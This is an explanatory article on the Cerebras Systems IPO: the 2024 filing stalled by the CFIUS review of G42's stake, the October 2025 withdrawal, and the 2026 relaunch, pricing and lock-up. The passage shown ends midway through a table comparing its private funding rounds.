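# Cerebras's second attempt to go public: the 2025 withdrawal, the March 2026 relaunch and what followed

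## What Cerebras is and how a company goes public

Cerebras Systems, based in Sunnyvale, California, makes AI chips the size of a dinner plate and sells them as a faster alternative to Nvidia's. By early March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Said to Tap Morgan Stanley for IPO Return* (2026), the company had filed new paperwork for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, and had picked the bank Morgan Stanley to lead it. People familiar with the plan said Cerebras could raise about $2 billion and list its shares as soon as April.

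Cerebras first filed to go public in September 2024 and withdrew the filing in October 2025. It never set terms for that offering, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026). Its second attempt succeeded in May 2026 and raised $5.55 billion, well over twice the sum in the March reports.

### The company and its chip

Andrew Feldman, who runs Cerebras, founded it with Gary Lauterbach, Michael James, Sean Lie and Jean-Philippe Fricker. The five had worked together at SeaMicro, a server maker that Feldman and Lauterbach started in 2007 and sold to the chip company AMD in 2012 for $334 million. In the founders' letter that opens its final prospectus, Cerebras (2026) traces its origin to two bets the founders made in 2015. They bet that neither general-purpose processors nor modifications of an existing design would be good enough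 for AI.

A chip factory prints many chips on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cuts the wafer up. A large AI model needs more computing power and memory than one of those chips has, so engineers spread the work over many chips, and data must keep moving between them. According to Cerebras's founders, data moves thousands of times faster within a chip than between chips, so they left the wafer whole and made one enormous chip out of it.

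Nobody had successfully sold a chip this large, 58 times the size of a leading Nvidia chip, and nobody knew how to power, cool or mount one without something melting or cracking. Cerebras spent about $200 million on the mounting problem alone before it had a working product in July 2019. It delivered its first systems in 2020, but the founders say it then found few customers outside supercomputing centres and the life sciences. They say this changed with ChatGPT, and above all in early 2025, when everyday use of AI models took off.

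That last point rests on the distinction between training and inference, which Cerebras uses throughout its pitch to investors. In *training*, engineers feed a model large amounts of data and adjust its internal parameters to reduce its errors. *Inference* is the use of the trained model to answer requests. It continues after training ends, for as long as people use the model, and its cost grows with the number of users, how often they come back and how much computing each answer takes. Newer "reasoning" models need more computing per answer because they work through a problem step by step before they reply. They produce far more tokens (the units of text, roughly a short word or part of one, that a model reads and writes), so users wait longer on slow hardware. Cerebras advertises inference up to 15 times faster than the leading systems built on graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip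 that Nvidia sells. That figure is a maximum and comes from benchmarks on open-source models.

The company makes money by selling machines and renting out computing time in its cloud. Each machine is a cabinet containing one wafer-size chip and the power supply and cooling to run it. Customers install the machines in their own data centres and can link them into a supercomputer. Cloud customers pay by the token or reserve capacity for months or years. The founders call the hardware revenue "lumpier". One big delivery can account for much of a quarter's revenue, while rental income comes in gradually. Total revenue rose from $24.6 million in 2022 to $510 million in 2025.

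### From confidential draft to first trade

A US company must register the sale of its shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), or qualify for an exemption, before it offers them to the public. The usual form is the S-1, which consists mostly of the prospectus, a document for investors that describes the company's business, accounts, risks and intended use of the money. The company hires investment banks, called underwriters, to manage the offering and sell the shares. Cerebras had more than a dozen, with Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Barclays and UBS listed first.

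A company can begin the process privately by sending the SEC a draft S-1 that only the agency's staff read. Cerebras had done this by March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026). If the plan falls through at this stage, competitors and customers will not have seen the company's accounts. To go ahead, the company must publish the S-1 and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts its formal round of investor meetings, according to the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*. The SEC widened access to confidential review in March 2025 but kept the 15-day rule, according to KPMG's *SEC to spur capital formation with new accommodations*.

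By then, the underwriters are already arranging early meetings, known as "testing the waters", at which large investors hear about the company and the banks gauge their interest. Banks often advise a company to delay its public filing until those meetings have gone well, according to Free Writings' *What's the Deal?* (2022), a lawyers' guide to the procedure. The meetings with analysts and prospective investors that Bloomberg reported for March 2026 fit this stage.

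Meanwhile, a team of SEC lawyers and accountants reviews the draft. Their first comments take about 30 days, or longer if the filing is complicated. The company replies with an amended version, the staff try to respond within about ten days, and this continues until all important questions are resolved. The staff also check the company's website and press articles for anything that contradicts the prospectus or should be in it. Free Writings gives the same timetable for confidential and public filings, so filing confidentially does not speed up the review.

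SEC staff check whether the company has disclosed what the rules require, not whether its shares are a good investment, so the SEC's clearance is not a recommendation. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* adds that the company and those who helped prepare the disclosure remain responsible for its completeness and accuracy. A business that depends on one customer can pass the review if its prospectus discloses the dependence.

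Cerebras published its S-1 on 17 April 2026, so the 15-day rule allowed investor meetings from 2 May. The company began them in early May, proposing to sell 28 million shares at $115 to $125 each (Renaissance Capital, 2026). A price range is provisional and gives investors something to react to during the road show, the one or two weeks in which managers present the company to funds and other large buyers. The underwriters ask each of these clients how many shares it would take and at what price, and compile the answers into an order book. The orders are not yet binding, since the law forbids binding sales until the SEC has declared the registration "effective", which normally happens after the stock market closes on the day of pricing. By early May, Quartz (2026) gave 13 May as the expected date.

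On that day the banks recommend a price based on the order book, and the company decides. A higher price raises more money for the company and usually increases the banks' fee, which is typically a percentage of that money. But the banks also have to sell the whole issue to clients they will want to sell to again, and those clients like the share price to jump on the first morning of trading. If it does, the company might have raised the difference itself by setting a higher price.

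Cerebras settled on $185 a share, far above its first price range, and sold 30 million shares. The underwriters kept $4.35 a share (2.35%), or $130.4 million in total, and Cerebras received $5.42 billion. The underwriters also received an option to buy another 4.5 million shares at $185 less the same $4.35. Most offerings include such an "over-allotment" option, typically for 15% of the shares and lasting 30 days, so that the banks can meet unusually strong demand.

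Trading on the Nasdaq exchange began the next day, 14 May, and buyers were due to pay for and receive the new shares on 15 May. In the first days of trading, underwriters may buy shares to stop the price from falling far below the offer price. Cerebras's shares instead opened above the offer price, at $350. The SEC warns that scarcity can push up the price at this point, because few shares outside the offering are free to trade. The 30 million shares that Cerebras sold were about 14% of its total.

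Founders, employees and earlier investors held the remaining shares. Most of these shares were under a *lock-up*, an agreement not to sell for a set period, typically 180 days. Underwriters ask for a lock-up because heavy selling by existing shareholders could sharply lower the share price.

Cerebras's lock-up ended in stages. Employees below executive rank could sell up to 2.5 million shares on the first day, and up to another 2.5 million on the second if the first day's closing price was more than a third above the offer price. It closed 68% above. More shares became available to sell after the company's first- and second-quarter results, and then on six fixed dates between 19 August and 28 October. The rest became available by 9 November at the latest.

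Staging the end of a lock-up spreads out the selling, but it cannot keep the price from falling. Pau, in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*, described a sharp fall in the six months after the IPO, which hurt employees who had kept their shares and investors who had bought in the offering. On 11 November the stock closed about 45% below the IPO price of $185, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026). The newly released shares are one of several possible causes. Nvidia, which had no lock-up to expire, was about 29% below its October peak on the same day.

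### Why the accounts go out of date

A company that files an S-1 cannot wait indefinitely to go public on the same accounts, because the SEC limits their age so that investors have recent figures. In general, the latest balance sheet may be no more than 134 days old, both when the company files and when the SEC declares the registration effective, according to Deloitte's *2.4 Financial Statement Periods Presented*. The limit is different for third-quarter accounts, which a company planning an IPO can use until about 45 days after its financial year ends. After that, it needs audited figures for the full year. If its accounts pass the limit and become "stale", the company must add newer ones before its registration can proceed, according to Troutman's *2026 SEC Filing Deadlines* (2025).

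For a company whose financial year ends in December, this creates cut-off dates in February, May, August and November. Each time a delayed offering passes one, the company has to add newer accounts and revise the text that discusses them. All four dates passed while Cerebras's first filing was open, from September 2024 to October 2025.

Under the same rule, Cerebras could use its 2025 accounts for the second attempt only until 14 May 2026. It priced its shares on 13 May. A delay of more than one day would have required it to add results for the first quarter of 2026.

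Most companies must include three years of audited income statements in an S-1. Cerebras needs only two because it counts as an "emerging growth company", a category for businesses with annual revenue below $1.235 billion.

### The other reviewer: CFIUS

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is not part of this procedure, but it is important to understanding the first attempt. CFIUS is a group of government departments, chaired by the Treasury, that examines foreign stakes in US companies for risks to national security. It can clear an investment, attach conditions to it or refer it to the president, who can block it. The SEC, by contrast, reviews whether a company has told investors enough about a foreign shareholder, not whether that shareholder should have the stake.

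Although CFIUS does not approve IPOs, a company with a CFIUS review pending cannot tell buyers for certain who its other shareholders will be, or on what conditions they will hold their shares. Cerebras had this problem in 2024 because G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi, was both its main customer and an investor.

### Timeline, 2015 to November 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Five former SeaMicro colleagues found Cerebras |
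| May 2016 | The company raises its first $27 million |
| August 2019 | It announces its first wafer-size chip |
| July 2023 | G42 agrees to buy a supercomputer for about $100 million |
| March 2024 | Cerebras introduces the WSE-3, the chip in the 2026 prospectus |
| August 2024 | It opens its inference service |
| 30 September 2024 | It files its first S-1 |
| September 2025 | It raises $1.1 billion from private investors |
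| 3 October 2025 | It withdraws the S-1 |
| December 2025 | It signs the OpenAI agreement, which it announces in January |
| Early 2026 | It raises another $1 billion privately |
| 6 March 2026 | Bloomberg reports the new confidential filing |
| 17 April 2026 | Cerebras publishes its second S-1 |
| Early May 2026 | The road show starts, with a range of $115 to $125 a share |
| 13 May 2026 | Cerebras sets the price at $185 |
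| 14 May 2026 | The shares start trading on Nasdaq and open at $350 |
| 9 November 2026 | Latest possible end of the lock-up |
| 11 November 2026 | The shares close about 45% below the offer price |

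## The 2024 filing and the security review that stalled it

Cerebras's first attempt to go public began with a confidential draft of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), dated 17 June 2024. The company submitted two more drafts by the end of August and filed publicly on 30 September. Cerebras (2024) announced the filing without giving a number of shares or a price. The usual figure for the size of the offering, $800 million, is an estimate from Renaissance Capital's *AI excitement in the IPO market continues* (2024). According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia rival Cerebras Systems files to go public* (2024), Bloomberg had reported the week before that Cerebras hoped to raise between $750 million and $1 billion at a valuation of up to $8 billion. The shares were to trade on the Nasdaq Global Market under the symbol CBRS, and Citigroup and Barclays led the underwriters.

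### The accounts in the S-1

The S-1 gave outsiders their first full look at the company's finances. These are the main lines from Cerebras' *Prospectus Summary*, in millions of dollars:

| | 2022 | 2023 | First half 2023 | First half 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 24.6 | 78.7 | 8.7 | 136.4 |
| of which hardware | 15.6 | 57.1 | 1.6 | 104.3 |
| Gross profit | 2.9 | 26.4 | 4.4 | 56.0 |
| Operating loss | 178.8 | 133.9 | 81.0 | 41.8 |
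| Net loss | 177.7 | 127.2 | 77.8 | 66.6 |

Revenue in the first half of 2024 was almost 16 times that of a year earlier, and more than in 2022 and 2023 combined. Gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of what the company sold, rose from 12% of revenue in 2022 to 41% in the first half of 2024. It still did not cover the $77.7 million spent on research and development in those six months. The net loss shrank much less than the operating loss, mainly because of a $30.3 million accounting charge on a contract to sell shares later.

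Despite its losses, Cerebras generated $311.8 million in cash from operations in the first half of 2024, after using $79 million in all of 2023. Much of the change came from a single $300 million payment that G42 made in May 2024 for machines Cerebras had not yet built.

The company also admitted to "material weaknesses" in its accounting, meaning gaps that could let a significant error through. It had too few people qualified to check areas such as revenue and inventory.

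### G42 as customer and shareholder

Almost all of Cerebras's growth came from one buyer, G42. The company disclosed in the *Risk Factors* section of its S-1 that G42 accounted for 83% of its revenue in 2023 ($65.1 million) and 87% in the first half of 2024 ($119.1 million). G42's share of hardware revenue in that half-year was 97%, according to Sacra's *Cerebras Revenue Concentrated in G42*. Other customers brought in $13.6 million in 2023 and $17.3 million in the first half of 2024, so the rest of the business was growing but was far too small to support a valuation in the billions.

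G42, formally Group 42 Holding, sells AI, cloud computing and data services to governments and large companies. Its chairman is Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family and the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In mid-2024, its owners included the Abu Dhabi government investment fund Mubadala, Microsoft and the US private equity firm Silver Lake.

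G42 was a shareholder before it was a large customer. In November 2021, according to Cerebras' *Dilution*, it paid about $40 million for 1.4 million shares, or roughly 1% of the company. In 2023 it bought cloud computing and then ordered three clusters of Cerebras machines. The $300 million payment followed in 2024, under an agreement made that April. Cerebras could spend this money only on suppliers. If G42 never placed the orders, it could demand the unspent money back and take over the parts Cerebras had bought.

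A much larger agreement followed in May 2024. G42 committed to buy about $1.43 billion of systems, installation and support, 18 times Cerebras's 2023 revenue. It was to place binding orders for the full amount and prepay them before 28 February 2025, while Cerebras promised it certain prices until the end of 2025. By the time of the S-1, orders had reached about $529 million, a little over a third of the total. Of this, G42 had ordered $178.7 million in July, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, took on the other $350 million in September and paid it up front.

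Gaining MBZUAI as a second big customer did not make Cerebras much less dependent on G42. MBZUAI's purchase counted towards G42's $1.43 billion rather than adding to it, and G42 had told Cerebras that any such buyer would pay G42 or an affiliate to run the machines, in buildings that G42 leased.

The two companies also agreed in May 2024 that G42 would buy 22.9 million new shares by 15 April 2025 for $335 million, or $14.66 each. That was little more than half the $27.74 a share G42 had paid in 2021. The price was also low for a company about to go public, because it valued Cerebras's roughly 130 million shares at the time, excluding employees' stock options, at about $1.9 billion, compared with the valuation of up to $8 billion in Bloomberg's report.

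G42 could earn the right to buy more shares by placing an order of more than $500 million on top of the $1.43 billion. It could then spend a sum equal to 10% of the order on Cerebras shares at 17.5% below their recent price. On a $500 million order, G42 would have paid $50 million for shares worth about $60.6 million, in effect a rebate of about 2% on the hardware. The right would lapse if G42 did not place such an order by the end of 2025.

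### Condor Galaxy

G42's purchases paid for the Condor Galaxy supercomputers. Each is a cluster of Cerebras's cabinet-size machines, linked so that developers can program them as one computer. Cerebras designed its system to connect up to 2,048 machines. The largest cluster in use in late September 2024 had just over 100, according to Constellation Research's *Cerebras Systems preps IPO*.

Cerebras sold G42 the machines for the Condor Galaxy cloud, which G42 owns, and charged G42 for operating some of them. Cerebras also sells computing time on Condor Galaxy to other customers, alongside its own cloud service.

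G42 was also a heavy user, especially for Arabic language models. Cerebras reported in *Business* that G42 had cut the training time of a 13-billion-parameter model from 68 days on a GPU cluster to four days on Cerebras hardware. Cerebras did not give the size of either cluster, so the comparison doesn't show how individual machines perform against each other. G42 later trained a 30-billion-parameter Arabic-English model, which Microsoft offers through its Azure cloud.

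Every system G42 had bought or ordered by September 2024 was in the United States or due to go there, so Cerebras needed no export licence for them. Their location later mattered in the argument over G42 and China.

### The notice to CFIUS and the switch to non-voting shares

CFIUS reviews investments but not equipment sales, so it became involved because of the $335 million share purchase, not the $1.43 billion of orders. Cerebras and G42 jointly notified the committee of the purchase, voluntarily according to NBC Miami. The shares carried voting rights at the time.

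Cerebras left the percentage for this stake blank in the S-1. The Reuters reporters Wang, Cherney and Hu put it at more than 5%, which is correct, but the stake would probably have been much larger. The 22.9 million new shares, added to roughly 130 million existing ones, would have made up about 15% of the total, before counting any shares sold in the IPO.

According to Mayer Brown's *Navigating Complexities for Tech General Counsels Understanding CFIUS* (2024), CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of a US business. It can also review even a small investment in a company that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, but only if the investor gets a seat or an observer on the board, access to non-public technical information, or a role in important decisions beyond voting its shares.

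In September 2024 Cerebras and G42 changed the terms so that G42 would receive non-voting shares. The cover of the draft that Cerebras (2024) submitted on 29 August lists only "common stock". The S-1 filed a month later had two classes of stock, Class A for the public, with one vote a share, and Class N, with no votes. Cerebras set aside 22,851,296 Class N shares for G42. The companies argued that a purchase of non-voting shares needed no review and asked CFIUS to let them withdraw their notice. CFIUS was still considering the request when Cerebras filed its S-1.

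The argument was reasonable but incomplete. Without votes, G42 could hardly have controlled Cerebras through its shares, but the rule on smaller investments does not depend on votes. It would still cover an investor with non-voting shares and access to unpublished chip designs, so the companies also needed to show that G42 had no such access and no board seat.

G42 could also have regained its votes. Owners of Class N shares could exchange them for Class A shares at any time, and G42 had promised only to wait until 31 July 2025, ten months after the filing.

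### The case against G42, and the answers

Officials said little publicly about the deal. A spokesperson for the Treasury, which chairs CFIUS, declined to discuss the IPO and told Wang and colleagues only that the agency was "committed to taking all necessary actions within its authority" to protect national security. The worry came mostly from politicians and officials who favour a hard line on China. They feared that China could use companies in the UAE and elsewhere in the Middle East to get advanced American AI technology that it is barred from buying directly.

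G42's past gave the reviewers grounds for concern. CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025) reported that G42 had had close ties with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and chips. Members of Congress, including Mike Gallagher, then a Republican representative from Wisconsin, had raised G42's Chinese connections before the Cerebras deal became public. In 2024 Gallagher said he was "glad to see G42 reduce its investment exposure to Chinese companies", which also confirms that the exposure had troubled him.

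G42 answered that it had already changed its practices. To secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024, it had to cut ties with Huawei and sign a national security agreement with the US government. If those terms were enough for Microsoft's deal, it is hard to see why G42's smaller investment in Cerebras should have raised more concern. One possible reason is that G42 was buying a stake in a US chip designer.

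Cerebras could add that G42's machines were in the United States. That addressed the concern that someone might ship them to China, but someone there might still use them remotely. The Commerce Department was concerned about remote use in January 2024, when it proposed that US cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report some of the large models those customers train.

Much of this dispute was about G42 as a customer. G42 could buy and operate Cerebras machines regardless of how much of the company it owned or whether its shares carried votes. The switch to Class N shares addressed the legal question of what CFIUS could review, but not the objections to G42 having the computing power.

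### Why the review held up the sale

Cerebras had planned to start its road show in mid-October 2024, about as early as the SEC's 15-day rule allowed. On 8 October, Wang and colleagues reported that the company would probably call off the road show. People familiar with the matter still expected CFIUS to approve the purchase before the end of the year, and said Cerebras would go ahead as soon as CFIUS approved it.

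SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras Systems faces delays in IPO as CFIUS review remains unresolved* (2025) described the committee's approval as necessary for the IPO, which was true in practice more than in law. G42's $335 million equaled about 40% of the IPO's estimated proceeds, and nobody could promise that the money would arrive or say how many shares the company would have afterwards.

After a refusal, the contract would still have required both companies to look for a "suitable economic solution" that gave G42 the same financial result as buying the shares. Cerebras warned in the S-1 that the two companies had not discussed what this might be and might never agree on it. G42's right to 22.9 million shares was worth another $229 million for every $10 the market price rose above $14.66. Someone who bought at the IPO could have found a few months later that Cerebras owed its biggest customer hundreds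 of millions of dollars in some form.

G42 supplied 87% of Cerebras's revenue. CFIUS had no power over the hardware orders in this case, but a public finding that G42 was a security risk might well have led other parts of the government to examine them. Investors would have had to guess how likely this was and demand a lower share price to cover the risk. Cerebras expected a favourable answer from CFIUS within weeks and had good reason to wait for it.

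Cerebras waited almost six months. Donald Trump's administration took office in January 2025, and in late March Cerebras executives were still waiting for the White House to fill key posts. One was the Treasury position that oversees CFIUS, and the staff were reluctant to risk a decision while it was vacant. In February Trump had set out plans to speed up foreign investment in US companies while tightening the limits on investment from China. The tighter limits could hurt G42 because of its history with Huawei. AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025) nevertheless reported that Cerebras's executives were confident the purchase would go through.

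On 31 March 2025, six days after those reports, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). Feldman thanked the leaders of G42 and the UAE. G42 had just over two weeks left before its deadline to buy the shares.

CFIUS does not publish its decisions, so it is uncertain exactly what it decided. According to Bloomberg Law's headline, the government signed off on the relationship, but EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras* reported that the move to non-voting shares had made approval unnecessary. If EnterpriseAM is right, CFIUS may have accepted that the purchase was outside its powers without judging whether G42 was a safe investor. The difference hardly mattered for the IPO, because G42 could buy its shares either way.

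But the delay had made the S-1 out of date. Its latest accounts ended on 30 June 2024, and under the SEC's 134-day limit Cerebras could use them only until 11 November. By the end of March 2025, it needed audited figures for all of 2024 before it could sell any shares. According to Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO* (2025), Cerebras did not update the prospectus after September 2024.

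## Why Cerebras withdrew its filing in October 2025

Cerebras settled its last issues with CFIUS on 31 March 2025, which removed the obstacle that had stopped its road show. In May, Feldman told reporters he hoped to take the company public that year, according to Newsio's *AI chip company Cerebras raises $1 billion in pre-IPO funding round* (2025), a reprint of a CNBC report. Cerebras did not update its S-1 that spring or summer. On 30 September, exactly a year after the public filing, Cerebras (2025) announced it had raised $1.1 billion from private investors. Feldman said the money would not affect the plan to go public, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025). Late on Friday 3 October, Cerebras asked the SEC to withdraw the S-1.

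Cerebras explained the withdrawal piecemeal. That Friday, a spokesperson told CNBC that the company still hoped to list as soon as possible and that Feldman considered the prospectus out of date (Newsio, 2025). On Sunday, Feldman wrote on LinkedIn that Cerebras had made a mistake by not explaining the decision at once. He said the business had improved and the company would file again with new financial statements and an updated description of its strategy, but he gave no date, according to Newsio's *Cerebras CEO explains IPO withdrawal, says it still intends to go public* (2025). In a statement reprinted in SiliconANGLE's *Wafer-scale chip startup Cerebras withdraws IPO filing after $1.1B round* (2025), Cerebras called the S-1 "stale" and the withdrawal an "administrative step" that would not affect the planned timing of the IPO.

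Some later accounts get details of the filing wrong. The subheading of The Next Web's *AI chipmaker Cerebras targets up to $4bn IPO at $40bn valuation* (2026) refers to a "CFIUS-induced retreat in 2024", although the article gives October 2025. Cerebras postponed its road show in October 2024 but left the S-1 on file. ION Analytics' *Cerebras works toward 2Q IPO launch as business scaled significantly* gives the right month for the withdrawal but describes the September 2024 filing, which was public, as confidential.

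### The letter and its legal effect

A company that withdraws a registration must state its grounds in full, according to the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission*. Cerebras wrote that it "does not intend to conduct the proposed offering" at this time, which does little more than restate the request. The company did not say what had changed since 2024 or when it might try again.

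In the rest of the letter, according to Verdict, Cerebras confirmed that the SEC had never declared the registration effective and that the company had sold no shares under it. It asked the agency to issue a formal withdrawal order, and to destroy any supplementary material it had supplied or return it to the company's lawyers, Latham & Watkins. It also asked for the registration fees to be credited towards a future filing. The SEC does not refund these fees, so the credit would be useful only if Cerebras filed again. The request is consistent with Feldman's promise to return, but it did not commit the company to doing so.

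Withdrawing a registration ends the proposed offering. The request takes effect when the company files it, unless the SEC objects within 15 days. A company that has already sold some of the shares must instead file an amendment to remove the unsold ones, according to SEC staff answers published by PwC.

A withdrawn S-1 and the request to withdraw it both stay in the SEC's public files, according to FindLaw's *Withdrawal of registration statement or amendment*. Anyone could still look up how much of Cerebras's revenue had come from G42 after the withdrawal.

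Cerebras could instead have amended the old S-1, replacing the accounts and rewriting the description of the business. A new S-1 filed at the same time would have needed equally up-to-date accounts, so withdrawing saved no accounting work. It also added little work, because the SEC lets a company reuse exhibits from a withdrawn registration in a new one. The company could also have left the filing alone, at the risk that the SEC would eventually mark it "Declared abandoned", as worded in FindLaw's *Procedure with respect to abandoned registration statements and post-effective amendments*.

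The main practical difference between amending the S-1 and withdrawing it was privacy. An amendment to a public S-1 is itself public, so competitors and customers would have seen Cerebras's new figures the day it filed them. After withdrawing, Cerebras started again with a confidential draft and did not publish its 2024 results until 17 April 2026, more than 15 months after the year ended. In the meantime it negotiated another private funding round and signed the OpenAI agreement. Cerebras never gave privacy as a reason for withdrawing, but it was a considerable advantage.

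SiliconANGLE made the withdrawal look more alarming than it was by writing that the technology industry had seen only a handful of withdrawals in the past decade. Its two examples were the office-rental company WeWork, which cancelled its IPO in 2019 after investors questioned whether its business was viable, and the software company AppDynamics, which cancelled because Cisco offered to buy it. About 548 companies a year withdraw a registration, according to PolicyRisk's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a summary of an SEC notice. That count covers all industries and is not limited to IPOs, so it doesn't refute SiliconANGLE's claim, but withdrawing a registration is routine.

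### The shutdown and the stock market

Cerebras asked to withdraw its filing on the third day of a US government shutdown that had left the SEC with a small staff. A company spokesperson told CNBC that the shutdown was not the reason, and the denial is believable. Cerebras had not updated its filing, so the SEC had no new version whose review the shutdown could have delayed. The shutdown could have slowed the review of a replacement, but a company waiting for the staff to return would have had no reason to withdraw the original.

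Weak investor demand doesn't explain the decision either. *AI chip firm Cerebras files to withdraw highly anticipated US listing* (Srivastava, 2025) reports that uncertainty over trade policy had slowed US IPOs earlier in 2025, but that they had recovered by autumn and investors had just warmly received Fermi, a property company that builds for data centres. Josef Schuster, who runs the IPO research firm IPOX, told Reuters that sentiment was "exceptionally strong" and that the withdrawal was specific to Cerebras. The day Cerebras announced its funding round, CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, announced a $14.2 billion contract with Meta.

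The earlier slump may help to explain why Cerebras did not list in the spring, right after CFIUS finished. Feldman made a similar point in Investment Reports' *Andrew Feldman* (2025), an interview dated 13 November, saying that excitement had been "muted" earlier in the year and was now surging. This growing excitement makes October an odd time to withdraw, unless Cerebras was not ready to sell shares.

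### An out-of-date prospectus

Feldman said Cerebras withdrew the filing because the 2024 prospectus no longer described the company. This is largely true. Cerebras had opened its inference service only a month before it filed the S-1, and most of its revenue still came from selling machines. Over the next year it moved its focus to the cloud. According to Szkutak's *A year after filing to IPO, still-private Cerebras Systems raises $1.1B* (2025), it opened five data centres in 2025. It also talked publicly about business from Meta, Perplexity, Notion and Hugging Face. An investor who read the old S-1 in October 2025 would have learned little about these changes.

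The company's statement also cited record revenue in 2024 and a likely record in 2025. Both claims were correct. Revenue was $290.3 million in 2024 and $510 million in 2025, Bloomberg reported from the second S-1. Cerebras also wrote that its financial position had changed "significantly for the better", but it left out its 2024 net loss of $484.8 million, almost four times the 2023 loss. Readers could not check the claim at the time because the 2024 figure was still private.

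The funding round had made the prospectus even more outdated. Feldman pointed out that it did not mention some of the new shareholders, including Tiger Global and 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner.

These problems meant Cerebras could not have sold shares using the old document, but they do not explain why the company withdrew it instead of updating it, or why it did so that week. Companies file amendments when their accounts go out of date or they gain new shareholders. The accounts had been too old to use since November 2024, and Cerebras had left them in the filing for almost a year without citing their age as a reason to withdraw.

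The claim that withdrawing would not affect the timing of the IPO is harder to judge. In May, Feldman had hoped to list in 2025. After 3 October that was barely possible, given how long the SEC takes to review a new filing. Yet in November he said the aim was unchanged and was to list in "the first part of next year". The most likely explanation is that Cerebras had given up on 2025 before it withdrew. By the end of September it had not filed the accounts it needed, and two days before the withdrawal The Next Platform guessed in *What Is Cerebras Going To Do With That $1.1 Billion* (2025) that the IPO would come in 2026. If Cerebras had already given up on 2025, the claim was accurate, but it referred to a different plan from the one Feldman had given reporters in May.

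### Dependence on Abu Dhabi

Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip* gives a less flattering account, in which Cerebras pulled the IPO amid regulatory scrutiny and concern about its dependence on G42. The regulatory scrutiny, a CFIUS review, had held up the IPO in 2024 but ended six months before Cerebras withdrew.

Cerebras's dependence on a few customers is a more plausible motive. Critics had attacked the company over it as soon as the first S-1 appeared, and The Next Platform thought the new funding would give Cerebras time to find more customers and so "sweeten" the IPO. The problem had not gone away. 20VC's podcast interview *Cerebras CEO, Andrew Feldman on Why Raise $1BN and Delay the IPO* (2025), released on 6 October, three days after the withdrawal, listed "Why 80% of our Revenues are in the UAE" on its agenda.

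An amended S-1 that autumn would therefore have drawn attention to the same weakness. The largest customer in 2025 was MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university that had taken on part of G42's order, so a reader could have concluded that one Abu Dhabi buyer was replacing another. By waiting until 2026, Cerebras could also include the OpenAI agreement in the prospectus.

This benefit would have been harder to see at the time. Cerebras signed with OpenAI in December, and there is no public evidence that it could count on the contract when it withdrew. It had also been willing to start a road show in 2024, when G42 accounted for 87% of its revenue. Cerebras did not mention customers in its October statement, but a company preparing to sell shares would probably not say so if its customer list were a reason to wait.

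### Private money

Most outside observers connected the withdrawal with the $1.1 billion Cerebras had raised. Schuster said it was "no surprise" that the company was holding off after raising so much. SiliconANGLE also thought the two were probably linked, though it could not confirm this. The Next Platform wrote that Cerebras had the money and the valuation "without the grief of an IPO". The company had indeed raised slightly more than it had reportedly hoped to get from the 2024 IPO, at a slightly higher valuation.

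The funding round mainly affected when Cerebras would go public. This is consistent with Feldman's assurance that the round would not affect the plan to list, because he was talking about whether the company would list at all. Cerebras needed cash in 2025. Feldman said it had increased its manufacturing capacity eightfold in 18 months and would quadruple it again within six to eight months. The round let Cerebras pay for that expansion and choose when to list, when it would otherwise have had to slow the expansion or rush out an updated S-1.

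Cerebras may also have turned to private investors because its IPO was not ready. Without a current prospectus, it could not have raised money from the public in September 2025. According to Feldman, it raised the private money in "a few weeks", which is less time than the SEC usually needs to review an S-1. Once it had that money, it would have had no reason to keep the old filing open.

Feldman presented the round as preparation for an IPO. He told Szkutak that companies often raise a large sum shortly before they list, from funds that invest mostly in public shares. He said he had chosen investors who could help "not just in this round, but in the future". Fidelity, which led the round with Atreides Management, is one such investor. A fund that already owns part of a company and knows its accounts is a natural buyer when the company goes public.

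The order of events fits this account better than a retreat from going public. The SEC made withdrawals take effect automatically partly to help companies that abandon a public offering and then turn to private investors. Cerebras instead secured private money first and withdrew three days later, when it could afford to start again. By 19 December, people familiar with its plans had told Reuters that it could file again as soon as the following week.

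## The $1 billion funding round and the March 2026 relaunch

Cerebras filed again on 22 December 2025, eleven weeks after it withdrew its first S-1, according to Renaissance Capital. It was reportedly aiming to list in the second quarter of 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems rekindles IPO plans, targeting early 2026 listing*, 2025). The new filing stayed confidential until April. In the meantime, Cerebras sold another $1 billion of shares to private investors at about two and a half times the price it had charged four months earlier.

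### Three rounds, compared by share price

Private companies sell new shares in rounds, which they label with letters, and the buyers in a round normally all pay the same price. Cerebras gave the terms of its last three rounds in the final prospectus. Alpha Wave, Benchmark and Fidelity each own more than 5% of the company, so it also had to disclose what they bought:

| | Series F-1 | Series G | Series H |
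|---|---|---|---|
| Price agreed | May 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| Price per share | $14.66 | $36.23 | $89.02 |
| Multiple of the price in the column before | – | 2.47 | 2.46 |
| Shares | 5.8 million | 30.4 million | 11.4 million |
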